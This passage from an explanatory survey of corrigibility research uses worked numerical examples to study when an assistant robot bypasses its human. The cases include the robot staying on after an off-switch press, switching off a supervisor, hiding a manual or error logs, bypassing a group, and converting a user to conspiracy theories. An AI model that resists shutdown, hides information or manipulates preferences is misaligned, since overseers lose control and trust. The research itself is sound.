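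In the 2025 version, Nayebi calls the design the first implementable framework for corrigibility and suggests how to build each objective into a language model. For example, deference could depend on the probability the model gives to a token that makes it stop, and truthfulness could depend on checks against retrieved facts. Nayebi is more cautious in the version for a January 2026 workshop, writing that the results are not "a turn-key solution for current LLMs".

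The design partly achieves what Carey wanted. A sign error in the task objective can't make R bypass H, because that objective is too small to affect the decision. Engineers still have to get the deference objective exactly right, since a sign error there would make R bypass H every time, but "wait for H" is much easier to specify and test than everything she values.

Microsoft has drafted a similar ranking in ordinary language. In September 2026 it released a 37-page code of conduct intended to guide the development of its own models from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). The draft puts human control above finishing a task. Models must accept shutdown and fail a task rather than work around the rules (THE Journal, 2026, *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*). Microsoft asked for feedback on the draft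 (Woollacott, 2026, *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*). A model that followed these rules would not need to calculate whether deferring to people is worthwhile. But a written ranking doesn't fix the weights inside a trained model as Nayebi's formula does, so Microsoft would have to test whether training on the code makes its models put human control first.

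## Costly questions, partial observation and several humans

Even if R has a good prior and an accurate model of H, its incentive to defer depends on how the game is set up. In the off-switch game, R makes only one proposal, and answering it takes none of H's time. H knows everything relevant that R knows. There is only one human, and her preferences are fixed. Deference becomes weaker or more complicated when any of these assumptions fails.

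### When asking has a price

In the hotel example, R believes the hotel is worth between −40 and 60. Waiting for a rational H is worth 18, and booking at once is worth 10. If answering lowers H's payoff by c, waiting is worth 18 − c, so R stops asking once c exceeds 8. This limit falls to 5.4 if H is right only 90 percent of the time. For the more confident robot, whose belief runs from −10 to 90, the limit is 0.5 with a rational H. In general, R asks only if c is below its deference incentive, Δ.

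For small decisions, most people would want this. Suppose a household robot does 200 chores a day, such as rinsing a plate, and thinks each is equally likely to be worth anything from −1 to 9. Asking about one chore then has an expected benefit of 0.05. If answering a question makes H worse off by 0.1, a robot that defers strictly would still ask about every chore, making her worse off by 20 a day to prevent an expected harm of 10.

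A robot that skips such questions still takes H's interests into account, because it acts without asking a rational H only if the harm it expects her veto to prevent is smaller than the cost of asking. For example, a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing a million justifies a question that costs up to 1,000. This limit is one way to define approximate corrigibility, but it depends on R's beliefs and gives no protection if they are wrong.

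R could also skip the question, start work and still stop if H presses the switch. This saves H the time it takes to answer, and a working switch takes none of her time until she decides to use it. The original game doesn't have this option, because H can no longer intervene if R acts at once.

### When the game goes on

The original game ends after one decision, so R gives up no future work by shutting down. Suppose instead that R works for H for ten days and proposes a different hotel each day, each worth between −40 and 60. On the first day, H presses the switch. R infers that this hotel is bad and doesn't book it. But if R also shuts down, it gives up nine more days of work, worth 9 × 18 = 162. R learned nothing about the other hotels from the press, so it stays on and proposes another one the next day.

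This fits a theorem by Elliott Thornley that *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) examines. Under certain conditions, an agent that prefers the outcome it expects from running to the one it expects from being shut down will reliably try to prevent the shutdown button from being pressed.

Part of the problem in the hotel example is that H has too few buttons. She can only approve the hotel or shut R down for good, so R can't tell whether pressing the off switch means "not this hotel" or "stop altogether". A third button for "not this hotel" removes the ambiguity. A rational H then presses the off switch only if she expects nothing good from R in any later round, so R has no reason to ignore her.

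This repair works less well if H makes mistakes, because a single press now decides so much. Suppose R thinks there is a 1 percent chance that its future work would be worth −162 to H instead of 162. She always presses the off switch if the work would be harmful, but she also presses it by mistake 2 percent of the time when it wouldn't be. After a press, the probability of harm is

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.02) ≈ 0.34

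and R carries on. It would comply only if mistaken presses happened less than about 1 percent of the time.

H also makes more mistakes when judging longer plans. Suppose she judges a plan correctly only if she judges every step correctly, and she gets each step right 98 percent of the time. She is then right about 82 percent of ten-step plans and 67 percent of twenty-step plans. With the beliefs of the hotel example, R stops deferring when she is right less than 69 percent of the time. Asking about each step separately would keep her answers accurate. But if each question reduces the payoff by 1, asking twenty questions would lose more than the 8 that R would gain from a perfect veto over the whole plan.

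These failures are fairly mild. The robot that stays on against orders still drops the hotel that H rejected, and the robot that skips a question skips it because it expects little harm. Strict corrigibility may therefore be the wrong standard for a useful assistant, but nobody has yet shown how far a robot can depart from it and still be safe when its beliefs are wrong.

Some recent models of repeated play give the robot a different reason to defer. *The Oversight Game* (2025) includes the off-switch game as a special case, but its agent learns from its reward when to ask and when to act, instead of deferring because it is unsure what H wants. In *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026), a simulated agent must interrupt its own rewarding activity to serve a supervisor. The agent switches the supervisor off unless the reward for caring for her is at least about 82 percent of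 the reward for its own activity.

### A robot that knows something H doesn't

H knows U in the original game, so she can't be wrong about the facts. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (AAAI 2025), by Garber, Subramani and colleagues including Stuart Russell, drops this assumption. Both players still want the same thing and H is still rational, but each sees only part of the situation.

In their main example, H wants to delete some files. Her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and R has written code that works on only one of them. H knows the version, and R knows whether its code is legacy (for 1.0) or modern (for 2.0). All four combinations are equally likely. Not running the code is worth 0, and running it has the following values.

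| H's system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Suppose R always waits for H. On version 1.0, running unknown code has an average value of −1, so she refuses. On version 2.0 the average is 2, so she agrees. The pair earns (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1 on average. R can do better by running legacy code at once and waiting only when the code is modern. H's decisions stay the same, but the pair also gains the 3 that she would have turned down on version 1.0. The average payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.75, which Garber and colleagues show is the best possible.

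R therefore bypasses a perfectly rational human. Some of her decisions turn out badly because she can't see the code, and R treats those decisions much as it would treat mistakes.

A more general form of the original theorem still holds. If R's observations add nothing to what H already knows, R can always defer, even if neither of them knows everything. If H's observations add nothing to what R already knows, R never needs to defer.

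### More information, less waiting

Garber and colleagues use three versions of the operating system and two types of code to show that R does not always wait more often as H learns more.

| H's system | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If H sees only the first digit of the version number, she refuses on 1.0 and 1.1 and agrees on 2.0. R always waits, and the pair's average payoff is 1. If she sees the full version number, she can also agree on 1.1, which is right for code B. But if R waited with code A, she would now agree on 1.1, where the payoff is −2, and refuse on 1.0, where it is +1. R therefore runs code A without asking and waits only with code B. The average payoff rises to 4/3, and R defers less often.

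R can also defer less when it knows less. The longer version of the paper, *Will an AI with Private Information Allow Itself to Be Switched Off?* (2024), gives the example of a bug-fixing assistant that works for either a novice or an expert. If the assistant can tell whether the code has few, some or many bugs, it asks before fixing them when there are few or some, and its average payoff is 11/6. If it can't distinguish "some" from "many", it asks only when there are few, and its average payoff is 5/3.

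More information never lowers the reward from the best pair of policies. It changes which combinations of decisions the players can make, and the new best combination may involve more or less waiting than before.

The same is true of communication. If R can tell H everything it has seen, it can always wait. In the file example she would then decide perfectly, and the pair would earn 2. But a limited number of messages can reduce waiting. In one of Garber and colleagues' games, R makes one of three observations, two of them rare. With no way to send a message, it always waits. With a choice of two messages, it can use them to tell H which rare observation it has made, and act alone on the common one. With three messages it always waits again. (With the numbers in the paper, acting alone only ties with a plan in which R always waits, but slightly raising one payoff makes it strictly better.)

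These results assume that H knows R's policy and can work out why it is asking. If she ignores what she could infer from R's choice to wait, more information can leave her worse off. In one example, the pair earns 1/3 if she sees exactly which of three situations she is in, and 1/2 if she can only tell whether it is the worst one. R would then have a reason to give her the less detailed view.

R bypasses H in these games only when doing so raises her expected payoff. Garber and colleagues argue that this is still a concern because a payoff function may leave out part of what people want, including the wish to keep control. They leave open how often such cases arise in practice, since their examples have one round and no penalty for asking H.

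### An assistant that hides information

If H decides whether to stop R based on what she sees, it matters whether R has reasons to change what she sees. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* for assistants that share the human's goals completely. An action interferes with H's observations if another action would have the same effect on the world and the reward but give her more information.

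R often has a reason to share information with H. In one example, R installs software on a remote machine, and the installation works half the time. H can then run an experiment that is worth 1 if the installation worked and −2 if it didn't. Without an error log, the experiment has an expected value of −0.5, so she doesn't run it. If R turns logging on, she runs it only after a successful installation, and the expected value rises to 0.5. By contrast, training on human ratings can reward an assistant for hiding error messages. Emmons and colleagues prove that if R knows nothing that H doesn't, there is an optimal pair of policies in which R doesn't interfere with H's observations.

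They also found three reasons for R to interfere:

- **To tell H something.** She asks for a list of available versions of a program. R knows which ones are compatible with her other software but has no way to tell her, so it removes the incompatible ones from the list.
- **To learn what H wants.** She cares a great deal whether a computer is built for graphics work and only slightly who made its processor. If she has to choose between two machines that aren't built for graphics, her choice reveals only the slight preference. R can make one of them look like a graphics machine and learn the preference that will matter for later jobs.
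- **To make H's decision easier.** She has to choose between two settings. One is worth 0 and the other is worth either 1 or 7. A manual gives the exact values, while a summary says only which setting is better.

The last reason depends on the noisily rational model. With the summary, H sees an average gap of 4 between the settings. At a noise level of 1, she chooses correctly 98 percent of the time and earns 3.93 on average. With the manual, she chooses correctly almost every time when the gap is 7 but only 73 percent of the time when it is 1, and she earns 3.86 on average. R therefore hides the manual. It would not have this reason to do so if H checked small differences carefully.

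If R and H can communicate freely, the first two reasons for interference disappear, because R can say which versions are compatible and H can say which machines she likes. Emmons and colleagues still expect interference to matter in practice, because messages take time to read and people and AI systems sometimes misunderstand each other.

Whether the shortened list hides anything from H depends on what she knows about R's policy. She learns less from it than from the full list if R might be removing versions at random, but more if she knows that R removes exactly the incompatible ones. Emmons and colleagues prove that there is always an optimal pair of policies in which R's policy as a whole doesn't interfere in this sense. They also show that an H who knows R's policy can keep accurate probabilities about the world even when it does interfere, though people rarely know an assistant's policy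 that well.

In an experiment with simulated choices between products, R had a stronger incentive to interfere when it had more private information. *The Alignment Problem Under Partial Observability*, a Berkeley dissertation, brings these results and the off-switch results into one framework.

### Robots that would rather not listen

Deference also depends on how R makes decisions. Neth points out that R may turn down free information if it gives extra weight to bad outcomes or isn't certain that it will update by conditionalization (Bayes' rule).

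One cautious decision rule starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by the square of the probability of doing at least that well. Suppose a hotel is equally likely to be worth 20 or −50. Booking then has a value of −50 + 0.5² × 70 = −32.5, so R doesn't book. If R could first read a free report that is right nine times in ten, a favourable report would raise the value of booking to −50 + 0.9² × 70 = 6.7, and R would book.

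But before reading the report, R has to consider everything that might follow. It would book a bad hotel with probability 0.05, book nothing with probability 0.5, and book a good hotel with probability 0.45. The value of this plan is

−50 + 0.95² × 50 + 0.45² × 20 ≈ −0.8

which is less than 0, so R refuses to read the report. A robot that maximized expected utility would value the same plan at 6.5.

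If the report is H's own answer, the cautious robot switches itself off instead of asking, which is harmless here. But if carrying on were safe and stopping were risky, as might be true for a car on a motorway, the same rule could make R carry on without asking. Neth notes that designers may want robots that care about bad outcomes, since many people do. The robot in *Inverse Reward Design* already plans for the worst case.

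A robot that doubts its own updating may refuse too, even if it maximizes expected utility. In the original hotel example, suppose R can read a perfectly accurate report but draws the opposite conclusion with probability e. Reading the report is worth 18 − 26e and booking at once is worth 10, so R reads it only if e is below about 0.31. The more confident robot refuses if e exceeds about 0.012. Such doubts are hard to remove, because even approximate Bayesian updating is computationally intractable in general. They don't matter in the basic game, where H's decision takes effect directly.

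Neth sees a dilemma for anyone who wants to prove that AI will defer. Strong assumptions give interesting guarantees but may not hold for real systems, while weaker assumptions cover more systems but prove little. He doesn't estimate how often deference would fail, but he argues that a single failure could be catastrophic if its effects are irreversible. He also argues that we can't assume failures will be rare, because people often send misleading signals about their preferences.

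### A human who is still finding out what she likes

H knows θ from the start in all four Berkeley papers. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies a human who has to learn θ by trying things. In each round she asks for one of several options, such as drinks, and R decides which one she gets. She finds out how good it was, but R sees only her requests.

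If H knew her favourite and only occasionally asked for the wrong drink, R could serve whatever she had asked for most often and make only a limited number of mistakes on average. The same rule can fail permanently if she is still learning. Suppose coffee is always worth 2 to her, while tea varies from day to day and averages 3. If her first cup of tea is bad, she asks for coffee from then on. R counts her requests and serves coffee forever, so she never finds out that she would prefer tea.

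R can avoid this by occasionally serving something else. Chan and colleagues prove that the pair will eventually settle on the best option if R keeps trying every option, less and less often, and otherwise serves what H has requested most. H only needs to request the option with the best average so far more often than any other.

They also found that people who learn well alone aren't always the easiest to help. With rewards of 0 or 1, a simple strategy is to repeat a choice after a 1 and switch after a 0. Someone who does this alone keeps returning to bad options. But when R helps her, it can infer from each request whether she just got a 0 or a 1, and use this to follow the best known learning strategy.

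Chan and colleagues trained robots to help simulated humans choose among four options over 50 rounds. The table shows how much each robot changed the total reward, compared with no help.

| How H chooses | R models her learning correctly | R assumes she already knows what she likes |
|---|---|---|
| Usually the best option so far | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Repeats after a 1, switches after a 0 | +3.75 | −1.97 |
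| In proportion to the chance that each option is best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| A noisy strategy from research on human behaviour | +2.43 | +1.28 |

In three of the four cases, a robot that treated H as noisily optimal was worse than having no robot. A wrong model of how she learns could also do harm, though one such model helped with all four kinds of human.

In another version, R had to choose in each round between acting and letting H act. The trained robot first tried the options itself so that H could see the results, then let her choose for a while, and finally acted on what it had learned from her. It deferred mainly in the middle of the game because it would have learned little from her choices at the start and no longer needed them by the end. Real people may learn in ways that these simulated strategies don't capture.

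### Several people, one robot

R and H share a reward function when there is only one human. If R serves several people, it can maximize the sum of their rewards, but each person may care only about her own. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) points out that the game is then no longer fully cooperative, and people have a reason to mislead R.

Suppose Alice wants a room at 20 degrees and Bob wants it at 24. Each shows R a temperature, and R sets the room to the average. If both are honest, the room will be at 22. But if Alice shows R 16, the average is 20 and she gets what she wants. Fickinger and colleagues show that a person can quickly calculate such an exaggeration when R uses a standard method of inverse reinforcement learning. R may therefore be unable to tell whether an unusual demonstration is meant to teach it or to manipulate it.

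No rule for combining demonstrations solves this problem completely. A theorem by the philosopher Allan Gibbard implies that people can manipulate any such rule unless it gives one person the choice, limits the outcome to two options, or picks at random between rules of these kinds.

Fickinger and colleagues suggest making people experience the results of what they demonstrate. If Alice has to sit in the room at 16 degrees while she demonstrates, lying lowers her own reward. They weight her reward during the demonstration by β, relative to her reward from what R does later. If rewards are whole numbers from 0 to M, honesty is always best when β is greater than M. In a vote among three people with three options, the share of preferences that gives someone a reason to vote strategically falls from 1/3 when β is 0 to 1/9 when β is 1. In their grid experiment, however, a strategic person became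 honest only when β was above 100. An earlier paper by Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) explored the same idea for people who demonstrate by choosing among options with different rewards.

Their real-world example is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users in 2016. Within a day, pranksters had taught it to make racist remarks. Fickinger and colleagues say this wouldn't have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts, where offensive messages have consequences for the sender.

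Having several people involved can also weaken the case for an off switch. Suppose R is booking one hotel for a group, and the hotel's value to each person varies independently between −40 and 60. Each person can veto the booking and does so whenever the hotel is bad for her.

| People | Value of booking at once | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.6 × 30 = 18 |
| 2 | 20 | 0.36 × 60 = 21.6 |
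| 3 | 30 | 0.216 × 90 ≈ 19.4 |

With three people, R does better to bypass them all, even though each is perfectly rational about her own interests, because a single press no longer means that the hotel is bad for the group.

### Preferences that the robot can change

People's preferences change, and an assistant can influence how they change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) therefore models the human's reward function as one that can change at each step, partly in response to R's actions.

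In their main example, R can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob doesn't want to see them and rates the first exposure at −100, but that exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates each further one at +100. If R adds up the ratings Bob gives at each step, the total is positive by the third step, so R converts him. Bob's original self would object to every step, although once converted he would object if R stopped.

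Relying on Bob's initial preferences doesn't solve the problem. If he were already a conspiracy theorist when R learned his preferences, R would keep him a conspiracy theorist even if he later began to change his mind. Carroll and colleagues also describe Derek, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet. An assistant that serves this ambition makes him a poet, and he then hates his life.

They compare eight possible goals for R and find a weakness in each.

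| What R maximizes | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| H's rating of each moment at the time | Rewards making her easier to satisfy |
| Her final self's rating of everything | Rewards any influence that leaves her satisfied at the end |
| Her initial self's rating of everything | Can lock in old preferences or make her later self miserable |
| The ratings she would have given without R | Can't help her preferences improve beyond their natural course |
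| Her rating at the time, with no influence on her preferences | Often leaves R little to do |
| The next moment only | Can still influence her, and makes R less capable |
| The ratings of one "correct" self | Someone has to decide which self is correct |
| A result that every possible self likes at least as much as inaction | Often only inaction qualifies |

Carroll and colleagues compare the first goal to that of recommender systems, which maximize clicks over time, and the second to standard RLHF. Changing how far ahead R plans doesn't reliably help. A robot with a short horizon may use clickbait because it ignores the later loss of trust, while one with a long horizon has more time to benefit from changing someone.

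An off switch protects Bob only while he still wants to use it. At the start he would press it to stop the conspiracy theories, but after R has converted him he would let R continue. R would then defer completely to the present Bob, although the earlier Bob would have wanted R off. Neth raises a similar worry, that even an AI that lets people switch it off may have an incentive to make their preferences easier to satisfy.
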